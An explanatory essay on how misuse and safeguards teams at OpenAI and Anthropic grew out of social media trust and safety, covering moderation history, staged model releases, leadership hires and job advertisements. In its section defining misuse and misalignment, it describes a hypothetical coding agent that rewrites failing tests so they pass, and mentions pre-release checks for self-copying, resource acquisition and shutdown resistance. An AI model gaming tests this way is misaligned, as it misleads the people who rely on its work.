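# How misuse work at AI labs grew out of social media trust and safety

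## Content moderation, platform integrity and the two kinds of safety team at an AI lab

Trust and safety is the profession that writes and enforces rules against abuse on online platforms. It grew up inside social networks, marketplaces and similar services, and deals mainly with fraud, harassment, spam, hate speech and images of child abuse. In the early 2020s, the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, began to set up teams that do comparable work for chatbots. These teams publish rules for customers, look for people who break them and close accounts. Some of their staff and many of their methods came from trust and safety. It is harder to establish how much the labs took from the profession, and whether it led them to focus on some dangers over others.

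### What a trust and safety department does

Companies divide trust and safety work in similar ways. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Key Functions and Roles* begins with content policy staff, who write the rules on what a platform allows and try to reconcile them with the law, the company's values and what users will tolerate. Operations staff run the review of reported or suspicious material, manage the moderators or the outside firms that employ them, and check the quality of the moderators' decisions. Engineers build the review tools and train classifiers, models that sort text, images or behaviour into categories such as violating and not violating. Data scientists estimate how much abuse gets through, often as prevalence, the share of all activity that breaks a given rule. Investigators trace the people behind serious or organised abuse, work the profession calls threat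 intelligence. Another group answers requests from the police.

In a romance scam on a dating app, someone might sign up with stolen photographs and send the same affectionate message to two hundred people. The policy already forbids impersonation for money. A classifier may detect the repetition, or a recipient may report the account. A reviewer then looks at the case and closes the account, and its owner can appeal to a second reviewer. If forty other accounts turn out to use the same payment details, an investigator takes over and tries to find out who runs them all.

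Alex Stamos, who teaches the trust and safety course at Stanford University, gives his students a simple grid for such cases. In *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety* (2026), he has them ask about actors (who is doing this, and with whom), behaviours (what they do, especially repeatedly) and content (what is harmful in the material itself). The scam shows why the grid needs all three parts. An affectionate message is harmless in itself, but the repetition and the stolen photographs reveal the fraud.

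Shulruff and Menking (2026) stress in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* that most people in trust and safety are not moderators. Outsiders tend to equate the field with moderators looking at horrible pictures, but the 47 current and former practitioners interviewed for the paper had worked in policy, management and many other areas. An AI lab that hires from trust and safety may therefore be hiring a policy writer or an investigator, who have quite different habits.

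### From a page of rules to a profession

For the first decade of the web, almost no company had a trust and safety department. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* recounts that site owners deleted posts and blocked troublemakers by hand, often without published rules and usually without appeals. Any systematic effort went into nuisances such as the bulk creation of accounts for spam. E-commerce brought fraud and fake listings, and then social networks brought more public posts than any site owner could read.

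Dave Willner joined Facebook in 2008 to help users reset their passwords, then moved to its original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies, according to *Dave Willner*, a profile by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank he advises. Accounts differ on what rules existed before his. *Free Speech on the Internet*, a New Republic article whose reporter met him, reports that Facebook had no official rules about speech, but Willner has elsewhere described a single page of things to delete, with no reasons given. He started with university anti-harassment codes but found phrases such as "hostile environment" too vague to use. His 2009 draft was roughly 15,000 words long and was meant to lead any two reviewers to the same verdict on the same photograph.

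Consistent moderation became harder as reviewers spread across more locations. Facebook opened an office in Dublin in 2009 and one in Hyderabad, with an outsourcing partner, in 2010. Other platforms also hired contractors to review content. By the mid-2010s, the biggest social media companies had hundreds of their own employees and thousands of contract workers on trust and safety, according to *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* by the law professors Citron and Waldman (2026). Citron had advised many of the companies.

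In 2013, when people were uploading more than 300 million photos a day to Facebook, the company relied mostly on users to find content that broke its rules. Jud Hoffman, who ran those rules, explained in an interview carried by the public radio station WUTC (2013) that Facebook did not use algorithms to look for nudity or other violations. It waited for members to flag them and used software to sort the flags.

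With images of child sexual abuse, by contrast, companies could pool the work. In December 2009 Microsoft (2009) donated a program called PhotoDNA to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation. PhotoDNA turns a picture grey, lays a grid over it and computes a number for each square. The resulting signature, called a hash, stays recognisable after slight changes to the picture, so a platform can check each upload against a list of hashes without keeping the images themselves. In 2012 the charity Thorn led the creation of a system through which companies shared their lists, and NCMEC took it over in 2014 (Thorn, *Eliminating Child Sexual Abuse Material*). The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, later added its own hashes to the NCMEC store (*Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of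 sexual abuse imagery*). Matching finds only images that somebody has already catalogued. Stamos stresses that the databases don't help against newly generated images, which have no known hash.

### Integrity work after 2016

Three scandals changed the scale of the work. Russian operators ran accounts posing as Americans during the 2016 presidential election. Facebook users in Myanmar incited violence against the Rohingya minority. And in 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) groups these with incitement in Kenya and worries about child safety as the crises that turned public opinion against the platforms. Vykhrest, who worked on TikTok's safety teams, criticizes the companies for taking years to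 cooperate. She writes that they had no formal means of sharing threat intelligence until, after years of Islamic State propaganda, they founded a joint forum on terrorist content with its own hash database.

The older rules handled the Russian accounts badly, because many of the posts would have been acceptable from a real American and the deception was about who was posting. Platform integrity is the part of trust and safety that deals with this sort of manipulation, including fake accounts, spam and election interference. Facebook called its main target coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning networks of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. Platforms also added such campaigns to their public rules. By 2021, when the Carnegie Endowment published *How Social Media Platforms' Community Standards Address Influence Operations*, the major companies' standards covered influence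 operations as well as hate speech and violence.

Ordinary moderation also grew during these years, for separate reasons. In May 2017, after a video of a killing in Cleveland stayed up for more than an hour, Facebook announced it would hire 3,000 more reviewers, an increase of two-thirds.

By the early 2020s, trust and safety had the institutions of a profession. Practitioners founded an association in 2020, which held its first global conference, TrustCon, in 2022. In 2021, a scholarly journal launched and two former Facebook employees founded the Integrity Institute. In *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*, Jackson (2025) describes 2021 and 2022 as the field's public debut.

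### Layoffs and political retreat

The "hangover" Jackson described came almost at once. Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022 and cut its trust and safety teams, and other companies made deep layoffs over the following months. In June 2023 the journalist Casey Newton asked whether the field had peaked. Two years later, in Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), he thought it obviously had, after rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft. He placed the peak between Donald Trump's first election and the start of Joe Biden's presidency. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hate speech and replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users.

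Writers disagree about why trust and safety declined. Jackson gives most weight to a long campaign by American conservatives, who accused the platforms of censorship, and to executives who came to see the teams as a cost. Newton adds that new European law left idealistic staff doing routine compliance work. Citron and Waldman go further, arguing that trust and safety is changing more than collapsing, as paperwork replaces real attempts to make platforms healthy. Jackson reviewed their argument in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (2025) and was unpersuaded. He attributes the recent surge in abuse to companies that had stopped caring about consequences. That seems the better explanation at least for Musk's cuts, which no regulator asked for. The retreat has continued. Stamos told his students in April 2026 that the profession was in crisis, and noted that Meta had announced a month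 earlier that automated systems would replace its outside moderation vendors.

The layoffs gave AI labs a supply of experienced people with fewer places to go. In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025), practitioners who wrote to Newton said the industry had shrunk so much that anyone who spoke up might never find another job in it. But the layoffs can't fully explain the labs' misuse teams, since Willner left Airbnb in 2021, before the layoffs, and went on to become OpenAI's first head of trust and safety. Many people also stayed in the profession. All but two of the 47 people whom Shulruff and Menking interviewed between June 2023 and July 2024 still worked in tech, in trust and safety or something close to it. Recruiting at professional events and by referral would tend to miss people who had left, however, so the share who left was probably higher.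 The layoffs may have increased an existing movement of people into AI labs, but these accounts don't include a count of how many moved.

### Misuse, misalignment and the teams that deal with them

Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system, as when a fraudster generates a video of a company's finance director and uses it to talk a clerk into sending money. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developers did not intend. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent in good faith to fix a program that fails its tests, and the agent might instead rewrite the tests so that they pass regardless of what the program does.

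A quick way to tell the two apart is to ask who causes the harm, as Stamos (2026) does in *AI Safety Part I*. In misuse a human uses the AI as a tool, while in misalignment the AI system itself is the source. Closing accounts, one of the older trust and safety tools, does some good against the fraudster but none in the programmer's case, because the programmer isn't the one causing the harm. Stamos warns students that with generative AI the "actor" in his grid may be the system and not the user, which is an awkward fit for a profession built around catching people.

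Labs mostly divide safety work between a safeguards team and an alignment team. The safeguards team prevents, detects and responds to misuse of the lab's models. It writes the usage policy (the published rules on what customers may and may not do with a model), runs classifiers over prompts and responses, and handles enforcement when it finds a violation, from altering a response to closing an account. The alignment team studies whether models behave as intended and how to make them do so. Its research includes reward modelling (training a second model to score answers as people would), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise work too long or too hard for them to check unaided). The names of the teams vary, and their work overlaps. For example, training a model to refuse requests for malware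 uses the methods of alignment research to build in a safeguard.

Part of the difficulty in talking about any of this is that "AI safety" means different things to different people. Stamos sorts those who use the phrase into four communities:

| Community | Focus | Time horizon | Key question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Existential risk from artificial general intelligence | 4 to 25 years | Could AI kill everyone? |
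| Fairness research | Biased systems and who answers for them | Systems already in use | Does AI discriminate? |
| Trust and safety | Abuse on platforms and how to moderate it | Now | In what ways do people misuse AI? |
| AI security | Attacks on AI systems | Day-to-day operations | How could someone hack an AI system? |

This distinction usefully describes the two groups' temperaments and explains some of their mutual incomprehension, since someone with a queue of fraud reports and someone worried about human extinction plan their weeks differently. The time horizons are its weakest part. A coding agent that tampers with its tests is a fault of present-day software, and Stamos's own description of how labs test models before release includes checks on whether a model can copy itself, acquire resources or resist shutdown. Labs have to finish those checks before release, whatever the ultimate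 fear behind them.

### What crossed over, and what it changed

Job histories, published rules and the labs' own accounts of their enforcement largely show which people, written policies, detection tools and habits of responding to incidents the labs took on from social media trust and safety. It is disputed whether that inheritance affected which risks safeguards teams took up and which they left to their colleagues in alignment, and the documentation on this is thin.

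Practitioners who write about the two fields generally don't describe one as growing out of the other. Vykhrest finds that trust and safety people and AI safety people are holding parallel conversations, and she wants the labs to learn lessons that she thinks they have not absorbed. Stamos says his own profession has decades of experience with problems that the AI safety field is only now discovering. Both have spent their careers in trust and safety, so they have some stake in its being seen as relevant. They are also describing professional communities rather than individual labs, and a lab can hire a dozen former Facebook staff even if the two communities ignore each other.

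The resemblance between misuse work at AI labs and trust and safety work at platforms does not by itself show that one shaped the other. If labs did inherit their choice of risks, safeguards teams should have acted first on abuses for which platforms already had names and procedures, such as fraud, child abuse images and influence operations, and more slowly where there was no abuser to ban. But a lab that had never hired anyone from a platform might well have done the same, because anyone who sells a chatbot to the public soon meets scammers and is subject to the law on child abuse images. Telling these explanations apart takes evidence about who proposed what and when, and scholars have collected little of it. Shulruff and Menking call empirical research on trust and safety beyond content moderation sparse, and the few interview studies they cite are about layoffs, well-being, the public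 interest and whether practitioners protect users or their employers. One of those studies included staff from AI platforms among its twenty interviewees, but it was about the strain of the job.

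## How the labs set up misuse teams and whom they hired

Policy researchers were writing about the misuse of AI before anyone at a lab had the job of stopping it. Three OpenAI employees helped write a report on malicious uses in 2018, two years before the company sold access to a language model and four years before it appointed a head of trust and safety. When OpenAI began hiring people from social media platforms around 2021, it already had views about who might abuse its models and how.

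### The 2018 report on malicious use

In February 2017, specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism met at the University of Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) set out the conclusions a year later. Its 26 authors included Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Clark and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, and Miles Brundage, the lead author, became OpenAI's policy lead, so both labs had senior people who had published work on misuse.

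*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper. Spear phishing, for instance, means writing a fraudulent message for one victim. It works better than mass spam, but researching each victim takes a person time. If a machine does the research, a criminal can send many targeted messages. The paper also predicted new attacks, such as imitating someone's voice, and attacks that would be harder to trace. It sorted the threats into digital security, physical security (drones and other machines) and political security, which included surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video.

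They wrote that work on AI safety dealt with unintended harm, whereas their own subject was people who meant to cause it. Labs later divided their teams along a similar line, between misalignment and misuse. Experts on AI safety helped draw the original distinction, and the platform professionals who came to the labs afterwards can't have introduced it.

Brundage and colleagues looked for methods in computer security, which they thought had more mature ways of handling knowledge that can be used for good or harm. They suggested exploring red teaming, in which friendly attackers try to break a system before hostile ones do, and responsible disclosure, in which a product's maker is told about a flaw before the public is. They also raised the idea of licensing access to a model from a central point. Two authors worked at the security company Endgame, but none gave a social media company as an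 affiliation. This is a notable gap, because Facebook's staff were dealing with political propaganda in those same months and had the most direct experience of it.

### Holding back GPT-2

OpenAI soon had a model to try these ideas on, GPT-2, which was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 the company announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a much smaller version instead, calling this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

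The phrase came from computer security, where it fits better. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser can tell the company that makes it and wait for a fix. OpenAI had nobody to tell, because the weakness was the public's readiness to believe fluent text. The delay could still allow time for research.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August, according to *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Four outside research groups studied the models under a legal agreement. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias. The University of Texas at Austin examined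 whether software could recognise its output after someone had retrained it on a specialised subject. OpenAI published the largest version, with more than 1.5 billion parameters, that November.

Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI reported that software could tell machine-written text from human text with accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but thought a usable detector would need at least 99.9%.

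Suppose, for illustration, that a site receives a million posts in a day and machines wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but wrongly flag 49,500 genuine ones. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI concluded that defenders could not rely on text alone and would also need human judgement and metadata (information about a post, such as when and from where someone sent it). Platform integrity teams had already reached much the same view after dealing with Russian accounts whose posts looked ordinary. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that it got the idea from them, and anyone who did the arithmetic might have reached the same conclusion.

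The delay couldn't stop other people from building the same model, and by August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Once a company publishes a model, it also can't take it back from someone who turns out to be a fraudster.

People who were there still argue about what the episode meant. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Brundage, who had by then left OpenAI, accused the company of "rewriting history" in a new post on its approach to safety. Both he and the company have a stake in how people remember the release, so later descriptions of the company's motives are a poorer guide than what it published in 2019.

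### Approving customers one at a time

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own machines. From June 2020 it let selected developers use the model through an API, which allows one company's software to send text to another's and get an answer back. OpenAI (2020) gave misuse as one of three reasons for not publishing the model, alongside the need for income and the cost of running such a large model. If an application proved harmful, the company could cut it off. This closely resembled the central licensing that Brundage and colleagues had raised two years earlier, although OpenAI presented it in the announcement as a lesson of GPT-2.

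Each customer had to pass a review before releasing an application to the public. The reviewers asked how risky the application was, who would use it, and how its makers planned to deal with abuse. They also asked how open-ended it was, because open-ended applications were easier to abuse. Using GPT-3 to sort complaints into ten categories posed little risk, but an application that let anonymous visitors type any instruction and copy out unlimited text could be used to produce propaganda for free. Developers could make riskier applications safer by limiting the length of the output or the range of topics, filtering the results, or having a person check them. OpenAI would also end access for an application with too few protections against abuse by its own users, so customers had to do some of the policing themselves.

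Social media platforms let nearly anyone join and then judge what people post, mostly after the fact. OpenAI instead reviewed business plans before the businesses opened, much as a bank reviews a shopkeeper who wants to take card payments, so in this respect its first misuse controls owed little to moderation.

In 2020 OpenAI published a list of uses for which it would end access, including harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking a grassroots movement). All of these were familiar problems on social media, but the list came out before Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, had started working with the company, even as a consultant. Some unnamed employee or adviser may have had platform experience. A simpler explanation is that by 2020, after the Russian campaign and the scandals that followed, anyone thinking about a machine that writes text would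 have named these dangers. That is a reason not to treat the overlap as proof that the labs' misuse work came from social media.

Case-by-case approval suits a small number of customers. By March 2022 OpenAI had ended the waiting list for its API, citing growing confidence that it could detect and respond to misuse. Open sign-up requires staff who can find abusive users, and social media platforms had employed such people for more than a decade. Willner's arrival fits this change, though OpenAI did not link the two.

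### One post, two kinds of safety work

OpenAI's March 2022 post *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* traced the company's misuse work to the 2018 report and to GPT-2, and did not mention trust and safety as a profession. Brundage was the first of its eight authors, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, was the seventh.

Leike's signature makes more sense given that part of the post was about InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI had trained to follow users' intentions. OpenAI had started that research to make progress on long-term alignment problems. Customers preferred the new models to plain GPT-3, and OpenAI attributed this partly to their giving fewer harmful or incorrect answers. The research had thus improved the product and helped protect against some kinds of abuse.

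Staff had also built classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, much the same categories as in a social network's published standards. They used the classifiers to detect violations by customers, and then to filter training text for later models. A person who worked on such a classifier in 2022 was doing both content moderation and model development. The two sorts of safety team were evidently still only loosely separated, at least among those who wrote the post.

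The post does not list Willner as an author or among the 27 people thanked by name. He had become head of trust and safety only a month before. But the acknowledgments end with "and others", and he had been a consultant since the previous year, so he may well have contributed. The post reported that people were misusing GPT-3 in more varied ways than the researchers had predicted.

### Willner at OpenAI

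Willner's career before OpenAI was almost entirely in writing and applying rules. After leaving Facebook in 2013 he advised start-ups, and in 2015 he went to Airbnb to build its community policy team, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. He also ran training and quality checks for Airbnb's wider trust department. Both jobs were largely about getting many people to apply the same standard to cases nobody foresaw, and had little to do with machine learning.

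He became OpenAI's head of trust and safety in February 2022, according to NDTV's *Amid Job Pressure, OpenAI's Head Of Trust And Safety Steps Down* (2023). ChatGPT was released nine months later, so its sudden fame can't explain why OpenAI chose a veteran of consumer platforms. OpenAI's customers were still mainly developers when it hired him.

The staff around Willner also came from other backgrounds. In 2023 he appeared on a podcast with Todor Markov, an OpenAI researcher who built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. Integrity Institute's *GPT4* gives biographies of both guests. Willner's lists the rules teams he built at Facebook and Airbnb, while Markov's lists Stanford degrees in statistics and symbolic systems (computing combined with the study of language and mind) and no job at a platform.

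Sahar Massachi, a co-founder of the Integrity Institute, joined the conversation and wrote about it in *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*. Massachi was sure that the two men were doing what people at social networks call integrity work. They weighed one good against another, dealt with users trying to outwit them, and found it more useful to think about bad actors than about bad text. The work also included unglamorous tasks, such as stopping OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, from drawing penises on the day it launched.

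Massachi went further and counted AI alignment as integrity work, because it is also a matter of structure, trade-offs and incentives. That description would fit many other kinds of work, such as running a hospital. An association of integrity workers has some reason to define the term broadly, and the narrower observation about Willner and Markov is more persuasive.

Willner announced his departure in July 2023 after about a year and a half. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI's trust and safety head steps down*, he wrote that anyone with young children and "a super intense job" would understand the tension. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, temporarily took direct charge of the team, and Willner agreed to advise until the end of the year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down* (2023). He has since co-founded Zentropi,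 which makes a small language model for classifying content, according to his Harvard biography.

### Anthropic's recruits

Three leaders at Anthropic made a similar move from platforms to a lab, according to their public biographies. Vinay Rao, a former head of Safeguards, holds a doctorate in engineering from Stanford and started out modelling semiconductors and doing research in oil fields. He then built safety systems for web spam, advertising, payments and the rental marketplace at Google, Stripe and Airbnb, before leading analytics and detection at YouTube (*Vinay Rao*, from Tech Policy Press). At Anthropic he was responsible for developing the detection and enforcement systems.

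Colleen Mearn, who heads enforcement and operations for Safeguards, began as an intelligence analyst at the Federal Bureau of Investigation, where she worked on terrorism in the Horn of Africa, especially the financing of the militant group al-Shabaab. At YouTube she led policy and enforcement on dangerous content, medical misinformation and the rules for earning money from videos, and she wrote a code of conduct for the site's biggest stars. She then ran trust and safety operations at Clubhouse, a live audio app (*Colleen Reding Mearn*, from the McCourt School of Public Policy at Georgetown University).

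Jacob Klein, the head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, previously designed Google's approach to violent extremism and then built the trust and safety organisation at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange (*Jacob Klein*, from the RSA Conference, a large security event). His team at Anthropic investigates abuse and tries to get round the company's own safeguards. This second task is red teaming, a practice the 2018 paper recommended that AI developers borrow from computer security.

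Of the four leaders, only Willner had worked at Facebook. Rao, Mearn and Klein had all worked at Google or its subsidiary YouTube, and Rao, like Willner, had been at Airbnb. Two of the four had protected companies that move money, where the typical threat is theft rather than trolling. The phrase "social media trust and safety" is therefore slightly too narrow for the experience the labs hired. Judging from their careers, the four would probably find payment fraud or a spam network as natural a target as hate speech, but none of the biographies describes how they set priorities.

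Mearn's and Klein's careers also suggest that the two roots, trust and safety work and security work, were not entirely separate. Both had worked in counterterrorism or threat intelligence, which are kinds of security work. Mearn did this at the FBI before she entered the technology industry, and Klein did it at Google. By the time such people joined a lab, trust and safety had already borrowed much from the security field, which Brundage and colleagues had recommended that AI researchers learn from.

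Turnover has been considerable. Rao is now chief technology officer of ROOST, which builds open-source tools for safety teams. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's separate Safeguards Research Team, has also left, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of safeguards research warns of declining company values on departure*. The biographies that give Mearn's and Klein's current posts are undated, but Klein's team was active in September 2026, when it published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its latest account of operations it had broken up.

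Google and Meta had run large departments for handling abuse long before either offered a chatbot, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were young companies and had to bring in platform experience from outside. At Google and Meta, the older work probably carried over to the new products, since the same employees could take them on without changing employer. Such internal changes are harder to trace, because a move from YouTube to Anthropic appears in a conference biography but a new duty at Google generally does not. It remains unclear how much of the misuse work on the two companies' models fell to the older departments.

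### From "Trust and Safety" to "Safeguards"

Anthropic used the profession's name, trust and safety, for its misuse team until at least the end of 2024. *Clio*, which the company published on 12 December that year, describes a tool that sorts conversations with its chatbot, Claude, into anonymous groups by topic. The paper refers to "our Trust and Safety team", whose members could look through the groups for signs of banned activity and then examine individual accounts.

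Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), last updated eleven weeks later on 27 February 2025, assigns enforcement of the usage policy to "Anthropic's Safeguards Team". The name therefore changed between those two dates, or shortly before the first if the old name appeared in the December post out of habit. Anthropic does not seem to have announced the change.

The team's work changed little when it was renamed. In December its systems detected and acted on activity that might break the usage policy, and in February the renamed team designed detection and monitoring to enforce that policy. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (August 2025) lists the team's disciplines as policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Apart from product, these are the functions the Trust & Safety Professional Association uses to describe departments at ordinary platforms.

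The company may have changed the name because "safeguards" can cover protections that no platform has, such as training a model to refuse, and it did add a research group under the same word in 2025. The political climate may also have played a part. Meta had loosened its speech rules that January, and American conservatives had spent years presenting trust and safety as censorship, so a company might have had grounds to prefer a more neutral word. Both explanations are guesses, though the first assumes less about the company's motives.

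Anthropic's recruitment system still uses the old name. The data behind a job advertisement first published on 10 July 2026 list the department as "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)". Two weeks later, Anthropic still publicly called it the Safeguards Team in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Recruiters have a practical reason to keep the old name, since an experienced moderator looking for work would search for "trust and safety".

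### What the job advertisements ask for

The table lists the main requirements in five advertisements for jobs below leadership level in Anthropic's safeguards work: *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026), *Enforcement Operations Lead*, *Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse*, *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Safeguards* and *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards*. SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and Python is a general programming language.

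| Post | Experience | Technical skills | Disturbing content | Work outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity analyst | Trust and safety, policy enforcement or threat intelligence | SQL or similar | Yes | Weekends and holidays, especially around elections |
| Operations lead | 5+ years in trust and safety operations, moderation or similar, with management of vendors | Reporting and dashboards | Yes | Not mentioned |
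| Exploitation analyst | 3+ years in trust and safety, moderation, counter-exploitation or similar | SQL, Python or similar | Yes | On call |
| Infrastructure engineer | 5+ years building machine-learning systems, ideally for fraud detection, moderation or risk | Python, machine-learning and cloud tools | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Programme manager | Several years managing machine-learning projects, with AI safety or trust and safety experience | Deployment of models at scale | Not mentioned | On call and during launches |

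All five job adverts mention trust and safety or moderation, but this experience is only an advantage for the engineer, and the programme manager can have AI safety experience instead. Platform experience is central only to the three enforcement jobs. Applicants for those jobs must also accept that they may see sexual, violent or otherwise upsetting material, a warning that social network moderators would know well.

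Some duties carry over closely from social media trust and safety. Anthropic wants its operations lead to manage "content moderation vendor relationships", which means setting targets for outside firms, checking the quality of their reviewers' decisions and planning how many reviewers the work will need. Facebook made an arrangement of this kind in Hyderabad in 2010. Anthropic's operations lead would also oversee user complaints about content, keep figures for regulators and reduce wrongful copyright actions.

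The analyst for exploitation would handle trafficking, sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) and bullying, and decide where permitted adult material ends and exploitation begins. Anthropic would like applicants to know the organisations that work on these harms, such as Thorn, NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation, which helped build the shared lists of known abuse images. For the integrity analyst, the company wants experience of "coordinated inauthentic behavior", Facebook's term.

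These details are better evidence that the labs inherited misuse work from social media than the list of abuses in OpenAI's 2020 rules. Any company that sells a text generator might think of spam on its own, but it would be less likely to come up with Facebook's vocabulary and choose the same partner charities independently. By 2026, however, both were common across the technology industry, so a lab could have picked them up without learning them from any particular employee.

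Anthropic also expects the integrity analyst to have worked with generative AI and to be able to write instructions that make a model review content. Reviewers traditionally applied written rules to cases themselves, but part of the job is now telling a model how to apply them. Anthropic offers the operations lead $230,000 to $270,000 a year and the infrastructure engineer $320,000 to $405,000, which suggests that it places a higher value on engineering skills.

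The language used to recruit researchers is quite different. When Anthropic introduced the Safeguards Research Team on its alignment blog, it invited "pragmatic research scientists and engineers with strong experimental skills" and didn't mention moderation or years of enforcement experience. This isn't enough for a proper comparison between safeguards and alignment hiring, because it is one line from an announcement, while the other evidence is five full advertisements, none of them for alignment roles. The difference does fit the contrast between Willner's career and Markov's at OpenAI.

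The five advertisements also come from one company and don't cover all the work of its safeguards team. Specialists in biological weapons and cyberattacks, for instance, come to the labs by other routes. Advertisements describe the people a company wants, who may differ from the people it hires. Anthropic tells people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement, so some of its enforcement hires may never have worked on a platform.

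### The staff without biographies

The careers of Willner, Rao, Mearn and Klein are public because each does something outside the day job that comes with a published biography. Klein speaks at a security conference, for example, and Rao writes for a policy website. Analysts who review flagged conversations usually have no such biography. Anthropic lists the disciplines on its team but not how many people come from each, so a team made up mostly of machine-learning engineers could give the same list as one made up mostly of former YouTube managers.

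Leaders are also an unrepresentative sample of these teams. A lab that wants to build an enforcement department has good reason to hire a leader who has built one before, and in 2022 nearly everyone with that experience had worked at a platform or a marketplace. Junior engineers could come straight from university or from another part of the lab, so the share of people from platforms could easily be much lower across the whole team than among its leaders.

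It could also be higher among contract reviewers, who are even harder to see. Anthropic's advertisement for an operations lead shows that outside firms review some content for the company, and their workers aren't on its staff. If the firms that review conversations for AI labs used to review posts for social networks, some of the most direct carry-over from platforms may be among these reviewers, whose names neither company publishes.

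## Turning a written policy into decisions

Analysts, contract reviewers and classifiers all decide whether a particular case breaks a written rule. Social media platforms struggled with this for more than a decade before AI labs took it up. Both platforms and labs have published accounts of how they do it, so this is the easiest of the labs' inherited practices to compare step by step.

### From a value to a revised rule

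Photographs of breastfeeding caused a controversy at Facebook around 2009 and 2010, although Dave Willner thinks there was little dispute about the aim, which was to let mothers post pictures of themselves feeding their babies and to remove other nudity. Policy staff turn a value like this into a written rule, such as a ban on bare breasts with an exception for breastfeeding. Reviewers need more detailed instructions, because the rule doesn't cover what to do if the baby has fallen asleep or the picture is a painting. Senior staff then label a set of example photographs, which they use to train new reviewers and check experienced ones.

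Once reviewers have judged thousands of pictures, engineers can train a classifier on their verdicts. Platforms have used such classifiers since about 2016, according to Bernard's *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025). The classifier gives each new picture a score. A platform might remove the highest-scoring pictures automatically, send doubtful ones to a person and leave the rest alone. A mother whose picture is removed can appeal to a second reviewer. Meta, Facebook's parent company, also answers to the Oversight Board, an outside panel of 21 human rights experts. The Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes its cases about Meta's automated enforcement. If appeals keep succeeding for the same reason, policy staff revise the rule. They must then rewrite the instructions, relabel the examples and retrain the classifier.

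In a talk at Harvard in March 2024, published by Iyer (2024) in *Transcript*, Willner argued that public debate concentrates on the choice of values, while most failures happen in the sorting that follows. He compared critics of moderation to the board of a nuclear power station that spends its meeting on the colour of the bicycle shed, because everyone can have an opinion about colours. Most people would agree, for example, that Facebook should allow photographs that have won a Pulitzer Prize, including the famous one of a girl hurt in a napalm attack in Vietnam. But a reviewer can apply that exception only by recognising every prize-winning photograph on sight.

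He gave several reasons why people sort badly. Someone making a thousand decisions a day can't consult a hundred-page document, so he put the practical limit at five or six pages. Reviewers read the rules a few times, form a rough idea of them and rely on it until a manager corrects them. The work is tiring and often dull, and people leave when they can. He said staff on Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams stayed about nine months on average.

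Facebook's guidelines grew to hundreds of pages, according to Just Security's *Is Generative AI the Answer for the Failures of Content Moderation?*. Reviewers can apply guidelines that long only if each handles a small part, and dividing the work always creates cases that fall between two reviewers' instructions.

### How often reviewers agree

Willner gave an example from Facebook, which was sorting images of child sexual abuse for the databases that PhotoDNA, an image-matching program, relies on. The company had twelve full-time employees who had spent a year reporting such images to NCMEC. When Willner and his colleagues asked them to decide separately which images to report, they agreed only about 40% of the time. This is his recollection from more than a decade later, and he didn't say how he had calculated the figure.

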